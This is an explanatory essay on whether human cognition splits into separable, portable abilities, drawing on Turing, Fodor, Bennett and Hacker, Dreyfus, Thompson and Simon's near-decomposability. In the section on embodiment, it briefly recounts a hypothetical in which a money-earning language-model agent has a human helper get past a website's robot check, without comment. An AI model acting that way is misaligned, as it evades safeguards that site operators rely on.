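# Can human cognition be split into separate abilities that machines could take over?

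## What it means to split human cognition into abilities

Human cognition is what people do when they perceive, remember, reason, speak, decide and learn. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers often describe it as a collection of separate abilities. Many claims about artificial intelligence depend on that description, because if a mind is a set of abilities, engineers can try to reproduce them in a machine one at a time, and perhaps improve on each. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the mind can be divided this way. In this report, a *capacity* is something a person can do as a whole living being, such as practising medicine or raising a child. An *ability* is a narrower power to do one class of task, such as mental arithmetic, that a tester can name and measure by itself. *Decomposition* means describing a capacity as the joint work of several abilities.

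A doctor is treating a man who came in overnight with stomach pain. She recalls that one of his pills can cause bleeding, and she infers from his pulse and colour that he has probably lost blood. She can see from his face that his answer of "not too bad" is untrue. Her hands are steady enough to get a needle into a difficult vein. She comes back an hour later, although nobody asked her to, because she cares what happens to him. What she does can be split into recall, inference, reading a face, steady hands and caring about the outcome. Another observer could draw up a different list, and it isn't obvious who would be right.

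Some of these abilities seem easier to separate than others. A pharmacology handbook stores the fact about the pill without inferring anything, but the doctor's recall includes bringing up the right fact at the right moment, which already looks a good deal like inference. Inference in turn needs starting points, which here come from the man's face, his pulse and her memory. Steady hands seem more independent, because a clamp can hold a needle still. Caring seems less like a fifth ability than like whatever makes the doctor use the other four. Still, some impressive abilities exist without it. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, does not care whether it wins, and he calls such systems "slivers of rational agents" at best. Playing Go therefore doesn't require caring, though bedside medicine may.

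### Turing's line and the Dartmouth conjecture

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, is the classic statement of the assumption that thinking can be separated from the rest of a person. It proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that one advantage of the test was that it drew a "fairly sharp line" between a man's physical and intellectual capacities (he used "capacities" more loosely than the definition above). The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players. He can ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but he cannot ask a player who boasts of strength to demonstrate it. Turing thought that dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin would not make it more human.

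Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and Turing inclined to the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking and supposed that most of the rest held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". That is at most a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. These were guesses, but they show that he pictured thinking as a small part of a person that an engineer could build without the rest. He was also not too concerned about whether a machine had legs or eyes. He took the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with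 people "in all purely intellectual fields".

One passage in the same essay is hard to reconcile with this. Turing was answering critics who listed things no machine would ever do, such as enjoying strawberries and cream. He replied that building a machine to enjoy them would be idiotic, but granted that the inability matters because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of a certain kind of friendliness between man and machine. So a capacity on the bodily side of the line can affect one on the other side. This matters in medicine, because a doctor may owe some of her understanding of pain to having been in pain herself.

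Five years later, the assumption became a research plan. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months working from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their list of sub-problems included the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity. They tentatively suggested that what separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking might be some randomness guided by intuition. They expected a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems, which makes sense only if a group can make progress on one without working on the others.

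The Dartmouth conjecture could be true even if cognition can't be split into separate abilities, because a precise description of one feature of intelligence might have to mention all the others. A full account of how a doctor infers might have to include her memory, her eyesight and her worry about the patient. A machine built to that account would simulate the doctor rather than one of her abilities.

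Much later research nevertheless went feature by feature. In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott (2019) described a recurring pattern of thought, "humans can do X, we can build a machine that does X", and traced computer vision, speech recognition and language processing to it, each with its own data and accuracy contests. He doubted that researchers could master such problems separately and then combine the results, because the brain handles all of them with the same basic circuitry and a list of separate abilities leaves out their interactions. He also complained that the approach had produced only narrow systems. This complaint is much weaker now that a single large model can converse, translate, write programs and interpret pictures, but his point about interactions doesn't depend on it.

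Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, argues that the habit of defining artificial intelligence by what a system does, and not by what sort of entity does it, goes back to Turing. This habit explains why lists of abilities come so naturally in the field. Morgan cites a 2016 Stanford report that adopted a definition on which a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. A long enough list of things done will look like a complete description of a mind to anyone who starts from that definition. Morgan objects that this sets aside the question of whether the two differ in kind before anyone has answered it.

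### Faculties and modules

People divided the mind into abilities long before computers existed. Medieval scholastic philosophers, including Thomas Aquinas, explained mental life through *faculties* such as the senses and the intellect. An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this "horizontal" division to Plato and Aristotle. A horizontal faculty does one kind of work on any material, so memory handles both numbers and dance steps. The "vertical" approach divides the mind by subject matter and may go back only to the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall at the end of the eighteenth century. According to a review in the London Review of Books (*Whirring away*), Gall thought the real faculties were things like mental arithmetic and that general memory was a fiction. His phrenology, which read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, collapsed, but the American philosopher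 Jerry Fodor revived the vertical idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which recast the faculty as a *module*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists his nine marks of a module, including domain specificity (it works on only one kind of input), mandatory operation, speed, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and informational encapsulation (it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows). Encapsulation is evident in a familiar illusion in which two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing in and the other with arrowheads pointing out, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor found modules in perception but denied that reasoning is modular, so on his theory a doctor's diagnosis is not the work of a module, though her vision may be.

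Philosophers have long questioned the division of the mind into faculties. According to the encyclopedia article on faculties, Descartes rejected a faculty of judgment because judgments arise from the interplay of will and intellect. Buckner reports Locke's warning against treating faculties as "so many distinct Agents", but he wants to keep faculties in a looser form than Fodor's. He means general-purpose powers such as memory, imagination and attention, which engineers can model as semi-independent parts of an artificial network, though he accepts that in the brain they may overlap and share many components. *Faculties and Modularity* describes the module as the faculty's scientific successor, and reports that researchers who think cognition depends on having a body in a situation have revived the old criticism against both.

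The most sweeping criticism, the *whole-organism objection*, is that human capacities belong to the whole living person and do not divide into abilities that something else could have. On this view, the doctor makes the diagnosis, not her memory or her powers of inference, and the five items on the list are descriptions of her rather than parts.

### Three meanings of "separable"

Much of the disagreement is about what makes abilities separate, and people use "separate" to make at least three different claims.

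Two abilities are *statistically separable* when people or machines that are good at one are not always good at the other. For example, if a few hundred doctors took a test of drug knowledge and a test of reading faces, and many did well on one and poorly on the other, the two abilities would be separable in this sense. This result would describe differences between doctors, but it would not show how the abilities are related within any one doctor.

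Two abilities can vary partly independently across people even if losing one entirely would impair the other. Suppose a doctor's score for recall is R = s + r and her score for reading faces is F = s + f, where s is something both tasks need, such as alertness, and r and f each affect only one task. If s, r and f vary independently and by equal amounts across doctors, the correlation between R and F is 0.5, low enough for many doctors to be strong at one task and middling at the other. But reducing R to zero requires removing s, which also lowers F, so a doctor who is barely awake is bad at both remembering doses and noticing faces.

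An ability is *causally separable* from others if it can be lost or gained without changing them. If a tremor makes the doctor's hands unsteady but leaves her recall, inferences and concern for patients intact, her steady hands were causally separable from those. Causal separability concerns what happens when something changes within one system, and it can hold even where statistical separability fails. For example, medical schools teach anatomy and pharmacology to the same students, so scores in the two may be correlated across the profession, but an injury might still damage a doctor's knowledge of one and not the other.

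An ability is *portable* when it still works after someone moves it into a different system. Causal separability doesn't guarantee portability either. Suppose the doctor recalls what she knows about drugs by thinking of the patients who taught it to her. An illness could destroy that knowledge and leave the rest of her mind as it was, which would make the knowledge causally separable. But if the same knowledge were moved into a colleague who had never met those patients, it might be useless, because nothing in the colleague's mind would bring up the right piece of it. An ability may work in a new system only if that system has most of what surrounded the ability in the old one.

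Each sense of "separate" has its own kind of evidence. Test scores bear on whether abilities are statistically separate, brain injuries on whether they are causally separate, and experiments that move parts from one artificial network to another on whether they are portable. It is easy to confuse these senses, for instance by inferring from independently varying scores that a machine could have one of the abilities without the others.

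Reproducing an ability in a machine also doesn't show that the ability is portable. A pocket calculator can add, but nobody moved anything out of a human head to build it. It shows that a system can do arithmetic without any other human ability, which leaves open whether the doctor's own arithmetic would still work if it were separated from the rest of her mind.

### Neural networks and the fine-tuning analogy

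A newer way of thinking about added abilities uses terms from machine learning. An artificial *neural network* is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes on the result. The network can process text and pictures because a program first converts them into numbers. Its output for a given input depends on how its units are connected and on its weights, of which a large network has billions.

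Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which Ott describes as modifying them to reduce a measure of error over the training examples. Suppose there is one weight, 0.5, and the input is 2, so the output is 1, while the right answer is 3. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight will lower the error. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which raises the weight to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the error is 1.44. Training a real network repeats this for all the weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

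A *base model* is a network that has had broad training but no specialised training. For a language model, the broad training consists of predicting the next piece of text across a vast and mixed collection of writing. *Fine-tuning* continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller set of examples, perhaps thousands of medical questions with good answers, and may change all of the weights or only some. Ordinary fine-tuning does not store the new ability separately. The same weights that helped the network write letters now help it answer medical questions, and changing them can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out something learned earlier. So even when researchers can inspect every weight, they have to test for causal separability rather than assume it.

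*Transfer* is improvement on one task caused by training on another, as when practice on chemistry problems makes a network better at questions about drug interactions. Unlike portability, transfer takes place inside a single system. It suggests that the two tasks draw on something in common.

The *fine-tuning analogy* likens human learning to this second stage of training, in which a comparatively small amount of further training adds a particular ability to a system that is already broadly competent. If the analogy holds, training gave the doctor her skill in diagnosis and might give the same skill to a nonhuman system. Adding the skill to the doctor requires only causal separability. Giving her skill to another system requires portability, unless that system can learn to diagnose for itself.

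## The objection that capacities belong to the whole organism

People who hold the whole-organism objection think the fine-tuning analogy misdescribes the doctor's skill from the start, but for different reasons. Some argue from who does the thinking, some from how reason affects the rest of an animal's mind, and some from the needs of a living body. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two, and they rule out different sets of machines.

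### Who has the ability

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees or is blind. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker based a long criticism of brain science on this remark. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) defines the *mereological fallacy* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) as ascribing to a part of something what it makes sense to ascribe only to the whole. An example is "Her brain decided to order a scan." Bennett and Hacker credit the point about brains to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Anthony Kenny and trace an older version to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man learns with his soul than that his soul learns.

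The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It makes sense to say that something thinks, sees or remembers only if it also makes sense to describe that thing as showing this in its behaviour.
2. It makes no sense to describe a brain, or part of one, as behaving in these ways. A child who thinks the cat is under the sofa can toddle over and look, and her prefrontal cortex can't.
3. So thinking, seeing and remembering belong to the human being and not to the brain or any part of it.

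The first premise allows for people who hide what they feel. *Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being* (2024), a chapter on Wittgenstein's remark, explains that he thought being in pain and showing it were conceptually connected, but that neither entailed the other.

The conclusion is about who has an ability, which is easy to confuse with whether the ability can be separated from anything. In *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), Kenny himself distinguished an ability from its *possessor*, the thing that has it, and from its *vehicle*, the ingredient or structure that gives the possessor the ability. For example, whisky is the possessor of the power to make people drunk, and the alcohol in it is the vehicle. You can weigh the alcohol but not the power. Some vehicles aren't ingredients. Kenny's wedding ring could fit his finger because of its size and shape, which can't be taken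 out of the ring.

When the doctor remembers that a pill can cause bleeding, she has the ability and some structure in her brain is its vehicle. Bennett and Hacker accept this. They call the brain the vehicle of an animal's abilities, meaning that the animal could not do what it does without the right neural structures. Their argument therefore leaves open whether the vehicle of her memory is more like the alcohol in whisky or the shape of a ring. The power to make people drunk belongs to the whole drink, but a distiller can still transfer it to orange juice by taking the alcohol out of the whisky and adding it to the juice. The ring does little to support the objection either, because a jeweller can make another of the same size.

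Bennett and Hacker compare the organism to an aeroplane, and say that the aeroplane flies, not its engines. That is true, but a mechanic can still take an engine off one aeroplane and fit it to another. Hacker also does not object to describing a mind as a collection of abilities. In *The Mereological Fallacy*, Smit and Hacker (2026) say that for an animal to have a mind is for it to have a variety of cognitive and volitional abilities. That is close to decomposition, as long as nobody then attributes the abilities to organs.

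The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected even to the part of the argument that concerns brains. In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), he agreed that it would be a fallacy to credit a part of the brain with belief in the full sense. But he said that scientists credit it only with a sort of belief, without the usual implications of understanding and responsibility, because this gives them hypotheses to test and helps them break complicated processes into simpler ones. *Does The Brain Think?*, a Better Movement blog post that quotes Dennett at length, adds the example of the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who said that pain is an opinion. The blogger doubts that this way of talking confused Ramachandran, since he advanced the understanding of pain in missing limbs while using it.

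Bennett and Hacker replied that if a part of the brain only sort of believes something, then the belief only sort of explains what the person does. One of their examples concerns patients who have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Such patients behave strangely when experimenters show them pictures under special conditions. The researchers Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one half of the brain doesn't know what the other half has seen. Bennett and Hacker think this merely redescribes the behaviour in misleading words. Yet they grant that the cut, together with the different work done by the two halves, partly explains why functions that normally go together become separated. That admission matters more for the question of separability than the quarrel about the word "know", because someone who accepts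 everything they say about language can still ask which functions become separated and when.

The dispute about language isn't settled either. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that their criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it. The lack of endorsement should concern anyone who bases the rules for a word on how competent speakers use it, because neuroscientists are competent speakers too.

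A rule about parts does not apply to a whole machine. Bennett and Hacker accept that ascribing thought to a computer doesn't commit the mereological fallacy, but they still consider it a mistake, because calculating, in the literal sense, requires a grasp of concepts and rules. A slide rule, they point out, yields the answer without anyone calculating anything. That example shows that a device can produce an answer without understanding, but it tells us little about a system that can also explain its method, find the error in someone else's sum and adapt the method to a new problem. In a person, these would be grounds for saying that she knows how to calculate, and Bennett and Hacker themselves hold that the more complex an ability is, the more varied the grounds for ascribing it. The grounds may still be insufficient for a machine, but anyone who thinks so has to explain what is missing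 without appealing to the rule about parts. Wittgenstein's phrase about what behaves like a human being also leaves open whether a machine could qualify.

### What reason does to perception

A different argument concerns how reason relates to the other powers of a rational animal. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), Matthew Boyle prefers a *transformative* theory, on which having reason changes what it is to perceive and to desire. He rejects *additive* theories, on which people perceive and desire much as other animals do, and also have reason, an independent power that monitors and regulates what perception and desire supply. John McDowell had taken a similar line in *Mind and World* (1994). He held that people share other animals' perceptual sensitivity to their surroundings but have it in a special form, and he didn't think this form consisted of a common core with something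 added.

Suppose the sick man's dog and his doctor can both see his face. What the dog sees guides whether it comes closer or keeps away. An additive theorist says that the doctor sees in the same way, and then uses her reason to draw a conclusion. On the transformative view, what she sees is already something she could put into words, doubt, check against his pulse, or give to a colleague as her reason for suspecting a bleed. On this view, her seeing is not the dog's kind of seeing with a judgment added.

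Boyle gives two reasons for rejecting the additive picture, and compares each to an old problem for Descartes' division of a person into mind and body. The first problem, interaction, is that if the doctor's seeing is complete without reason, it seems merely to push her towards a belief, as a blow to the head might. It needs to support the belief, and it is hard to see how a power added from outside could make it do that. The second problem, unity, is that if reason monitored an animal's perceptions from outside, there would be no obvious grounds for counting them as its own. The natural report would be "it sees a pale man", but the doctor says "I see a pale man". Boyle concludes from these problems that human reason is not a separate component of a human being. The objector must also show that reason therefore can't exist in anything else.

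Boyle and McDowell hold that reason transforms perception in the sense that it changes what kind of state perceiving is. This doesn't require reason to be able to overrule every appearance. An additive theorist might object that if reason changed everything it joined, it would change the arrowhead illusion, which persists after the lines are measured. But a person who has measured the lines can say how they look and decline to believe it, and a dog can do neither with its visual impressions. The illusion does limit the argument, because it shows that such a transformation is compatible with a good deal of causal independence, since the lines look the way they do whatever the person concludes about them.

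A better reply is to question the objector's step from the claim that a full account of human perception must mention reason to the claim that a full account of reason must mention human perception. Boyle's difficulties are about the first claim, but the objector needs the second. Compare learning to read, which changes how writing looks. A literate adult can hardly see the word "bread" as a row of marks, and we can't fully describe how she sees it without mentioning that she reads. It doesn't follow that reading requires having once seen the marks as an illiterate child does, or even having eyes, since people read Braille with their fingers. In the same way, the first claim about perception and reason may be true without the second.

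A transformative theorist can resist this by denying that humans and machines could have the same capacity to reason. On this view, reason is the form that a whole human life takes, so what a machine had would be something else. But McDowell accepts that dogs see, even though their seeing lacks the form that ours has. By the same standard, a machine might reason in a different way, and the argument would show only that it can't reason as people do. To show that it can't reason at all, someone would have to show that reason can exist only as the form of an animal's life, and neither of Boyle's problems shows that.

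The argument does give reason to doubt that an ability can be copied from one system to another. If the doctor's reasoning has changed her perception and her perception supplies her reasons, an engineer couldn't expect her reasoning to work unchanged elsewhere. A similar worry applies to fine-tuned networks, because their abilities share weights. The argument leaves open whether someone could build a reasoner without copying one.

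### Whether thinking needs a living body

The claim that reason belongs only to an animal's life needs an argument of its own, and a long tradition has tried to supply one:

1. To have a skill, to mean something or to care about something, a being must be such that some things matter to it and others don't.
2. Things matter only to a being with a living body, because such a being has needs and can fail to meet them.
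3. So nothing without a living body can have skills, mean anything or care.

Hubert Dreyfus argued for the part of the objection about skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he denied that people cope with everyday situations by looking up facts and applying rules to them. A good driver sees that the child on the pavement matters and the colour of the parked car doesn't. Dreyfus thought that people can do this because they have bodies that move in certain ways and needs that make some things stand out. A program that started from a list of facts would need more facts to work out which ones were relevant. His main target was software written as explicit rules. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from examples, so this part of his criticism no longer applies to them, though his point about needs still might. In a 2007 article he said that a program with human-like intelligence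 would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures and pains. This claim is only about human-like intelligence, so it is weaker than the claim that any intelligent program would need such a model.

Evan Thompson argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that meaning begins with beings that must act to go on existing, even ones as simple as bacteria. A bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar molecule is the same whether or not the bacterium is there, but it is food only because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it doesn't need to keep the room warm to go on existing.

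Hanna makes the most uncompromising version of this objection in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*. He defines intelligence as a combination of consciousness, self-consciousness, perception, conceptual thought, caring, free will and practical agency, and says that it isn't "actually or possibly detachable" from the whole healthy human animal in its natural and social setting. He compares looking for it in the brain to looking for a university in its administration building. He concludes that no machine could be intelligent or equal what intelligent people achieve, and gives ten reasons why no machine could match the philosopher Immanuel Kant. For some of these he cites Landgrebe and Smith, who argue from the mathematics of complex systems.

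*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell 2021) makes the objection more cautiously. Mitchell lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about artificial intelligence. She cites research suggesting that the brain's systems for thinking are richly linked to those for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts draw on bodily experience. She says human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it isn't clear these can be separated. This raises a doubt about separability but doesn't disprove it, since two systems would also be richly linked if each merely used the other's results. Mitchell also compares the neural networks of the time to a brain in a vat, which takes in data and issues instructions without acting on the world.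 That comparison fits less well now that language models can use software tools and respond to what the tools return.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) reply to this tradition in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define *embodiment* as presence in physical space, and *grounding* as whatever ties symbols to things outside the symbols in a consistent, causal way. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that none of these needs a body. They say prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text very well from the statistics of text alone. Understanding causes requires acting and observing the result, but a program can act on files and websites. Learning from experience requires a way to tell better states from worse ones and a way to reach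 the better ones, and programs without bodies have learned chess and Go to a superhuman level. Motivation requires a ranking of states, which must come from outside the symbols but needn't come from hunger. They describe survival as a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and say a different goal might do as well if it were difficult enough.

They illustrate this with a language model that has to earn a certain sum of money online by a deadline. It offers to fix code, builds small software tools to sell, compares what each brings in and shifts its effort accordingly. A human helper carries out its instructions, such as getting past a website's check for robots, but contributes no ideas.

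This works fairly well against the claims about skill and meaning, at least for skills people use at a desk. A price on a website matters to the agent's task, and the agent finds out whether it judged the price correctly. But the example is hypothetical, and Ma and Narayanan assume that such a capable agent could be built, which is part of what Dreyfus doubted. The example also relies on a person to set the goal and do any physical work. They concede a lot on physical intuition, such as the feel for a difficult vein. They think a system could in theory learn it from images and sound, but they accept that having a body may be the only practical way. Medicine often requires this intuition, even though they say intelligence does not.

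The reply is weakest on caring. Ma and Narayanan class caring with consciousness as a human property that intelligence doesn't require, and say that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals. Thompson would probably answer that a goal someone else assigns doesn't matter to the program the way sugar matters to the bacterium. That difference doesn't count under Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence, and much of their argument depends on that definition. (The philosopher Edward Feser objects to defining intelligence by a list at all.) Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, note that the user or trainer supplies the motivation even for advanced systems. This arrangement could partly work in a hospital. A machine told to check on the patient every hour would do so. The doctor came back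 because she was worried, and the same worry might have brought her back after ten minutes, or made her ring the patient's daughter, without anyone scheduling either. Whether a machine could do as much with goals people gave it is partly a question about behaviour, which a definition can't settle.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence whenever it gets its results by a process unlike ours. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. If a network has learned a general method of addition, it can add, even if the method is nothing like the one children learn in school. A network that had only memorised a table of sums couldn't add in this sense, because it would fail on sums outside the table. They also warn against building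 facts about physical implementation into the definition of a competence. If thinking is defined as something that living tissue does, then no silicon machine can think, but that conclusion follows from the definition and not from any experiment.

That warning applies to some of Hanna's ten reasons more than others. The first is that only animals can be conscious, so a machine, which is not an animal, can't be. Nobody could test this by examining a machine, and someone who doubted the conclusion would have the same doubt about the premise. His claim that some illegible or nonsensical texts defeat every computer, although Kant could have read them, can be tested by giving a computer the texts. The claim that machines can never equal human achievements can also be tested. Go-playing programs already beat the best human players, so Hanna has to either exclude winning at Go from the achievements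 he means or accept that the claim is false. Thompson has a better answer to the charge of chauvinism. He offers an account of why anything matters to anyone, in which being alive is more than an implementation detail, and he doesn't simply define thinking as something that happens in living tissue. A critic has to show that things could matter to something that isn't alive, and the example of an adding machine doesn't show that.

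Millière and Rathkopf describe a further error, *auxiliary oversight*, in which a tester takes a failure as proof that a machine lacks an ability when something else caused the failure. Researchers gave language models puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", and the models did about as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that performance fell, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. If Webb and colleagues were right, the models could reason by analogy but failed because they counted poorly. An objector therefore can't infer from a failed task that every ability it requires is missing. A defender who says that counting and analogy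 are different abilities still has to show that the models can solve the analogies when they have help with counting.

### Analysing a capacity without removing its parts

Most of these replies rely on a general method of explanation that Robert Cummins described in a 1975 article, *Functional Analysis*. To explain how a system can do something complicated, you find simpler things that it or its parts can do and show how these, organised in the right way, amount to the complicated thing. Cummins's example was an assembly line, where each station does one simple job and the line as a whole makes the product.

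Long multiplication works the same way. To multiply 27 by 14, you add 27 × 4 = 108 and 27 × 10 = 270 to get 378. Imagine an office in which one clerk knows the multiplication table up to nine times nine, another adds, another writes a zero on the end of a number, and a messenger carries slips of paper between them in a fixed order. The office can multiply 27 by 14 even though no one in it can. Dennett proposed explaining minds this way. A theorist divides the person into simpler agents, which Dennett called *homunculi* (little men), and keeps dividing those until they are so stupid that a machine could replace them. The regress ends because each level needs less intelligence than the one above it.

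Functional analysis therefore answers the objection that parts lacking a capacity can't jointly produce it in the whole. It is also compatible with much of the whole-organism view. *Personal and sub-personal*, which defends a distinction that Dennett drew in 1969 and later gave up, holds that mental causes come into view only when we talk about persons, but that this needn't interfere with the scientific study of what goes on inside them. On this account, a psychologist can still analyse how the doctor is able to make a diagnosis.

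But an analysis of a capacity into steps can be correct even if no separate, removable part performs each step. The office has a clerk for each job, so the manager can replace the one who adds. The same analysis applies to a person who does all the steps alone with pencil and paper, yet she may use the same memory and attention for every step. Cummins himself, in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983), distinguished analysing a capacity from analysing a system into its components.

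An ability can be causally separable even if no single component of the system is responsible for it. As an artificial example, suppose a system contains two adjustable numbers, u = 3 and v = 1. Its score on one task is u + v, which is 4, and its score on another is u − v, which is 2, where 0 is the score it would get by guessing. A tester would list two abilities, but each number affects both. Setting v to 0 changes both scores to 3, and setting u to 0 instead changes them to 1 and −1. Someone who knew the whole arrangement could still remove the first ability and spare the second by setting u to 1 and v to −1, which gives scores of 0 and 2.

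Moving an ability to another system is harder than removing it. Suppose an engineer copies u = 3 into a second system, where v is 5. That system will score 8 on the first task, which is twice the original's score, and −2 on the second, which is worse than guessing.

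## Theories of systems that can and cannot be taken apart

In the example of the two adjustable numbers, changing either one changed both scores. A shelf of clocks is the opposite extreme, because the clocks have no effect on one another. Most real systems lie between these extremes, and the American social scientist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the best-known account of these systems.

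### Strong links and weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The invented numbers below show how fast heat moves between two cubicles, in degrees per hour for each degree of temperature difference.

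| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees and those in room B at 18 and 12. At first, A1 loses heat to A2 at 1 × (30 − 20) = 10 degrees per hour, but to B1 at only 0.01 × (30 − 18) = 0.12. After two hours, the cubicles in A are at 24.9 and 24.7 degrees and those in B at 15.3 and 15.1. A prediction that ignored room B completely would have given 25.1 and 24.9 for room A, an error of only 0.2 degrees.

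Over several days, the weak links have a large effect. After a hundred hours, room A has fallen to about 20.7 degrees and room B has risen to about 19.3. But room A responds only to the total heat in room B. Whatever A1 loses to A2 stays in the room, so the sum of A's two temperatures changes at a rate of 0.01 × [(B1 + B2) − (A1 + A2)]. If B's cubicles had started at 28 and 2 instead of 18 and 12, the sum for room A would have changed in exactly the same way. In a less symmetrical building this would be true only approximately, and only after the temperatures within each room had evened out. Simon stated both results in general form, writing that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" in the long run.

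This suggests a way to choose between rival lists of abilities. If an observer grouped A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, the strong links would run between the groups, and nobody could predict either group alone for even a few minutes. By the same reasoning, the best list of the doctor's abilities puts processes that interact strongly under the same ability. Finding that list would require measuring how each process affects the others.

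The parts of a nearly decomposable system are causally separable only in a limited sense. If a builder sealed off room B, the temperatures in room A's cubicles would even out about as fast as before, but the room would settle at 25 degrees instead of 20. If he moved room A next to a furnace, its temperatures would also even out within a couple of hours, but the room would then slowly heat up. Room A would therefore seem separable and portable in a short test but not in a long one. Some disagreements about the mind may also come from looking at different timescales. The arrowhead illusion persists after someone has measured the lines, yet years of reading change how writing looks. Both facts are compatible with a mind whose parts are nearly independent over a second but closely linked over a lifetime.

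Simon noticed exceptions to the block pattern. In an economy, consumption has strong links to most industries, so it doesn't fit inside any one block. The doctor's concern for her patient might play a similar role in her mind. Simon also pointed out that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so neighbouring regions of a brain need not form a block.

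### Why evolution might favour separable parts

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but he thought they were common in nature. He explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and customers' phone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption makes him lose only the one he is working on.

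Suppose each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in 0.99^1000 of his attempts, or about 44 in a million, while Hora finishes an assembly in 0.99^10 of his, or about nine in ten. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but he used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per completed assembly. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of teaching notes for a computing course, corrects this. On average it takes T = 1/0.99 tries to add a part, and each failure means rebuilding everything before it, so assembling k parts takes T + T² + … + T^k steps. Tempus therefore needs 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, which makes Hora 1,973 times as fast, an advantage still large enough to support Simon's point.

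This can work in evolution without a watchmaker. Parts come together by chance, stable combinations last, and the ones that last become parts of something larger. Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously for biology, because they rested on unrealistic assumptions. But he concluded that, of all possible complex forms, the hierarchical ones are those that "have the time to evolve".

Simon's argument is weaker for minds than for watches. It explains how a complex thing could get built, but parts that arose separately can become closely linked afterwards. Inference and recall may also never have been separate units that were later joined. And people may see hierarchy where there isn't any. Saltzer mentions that meteorologists model the weather hierarchically only because this makes the model manageable. Simon suspected that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems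 that have no hierarchy.

### Noise as evidence against components

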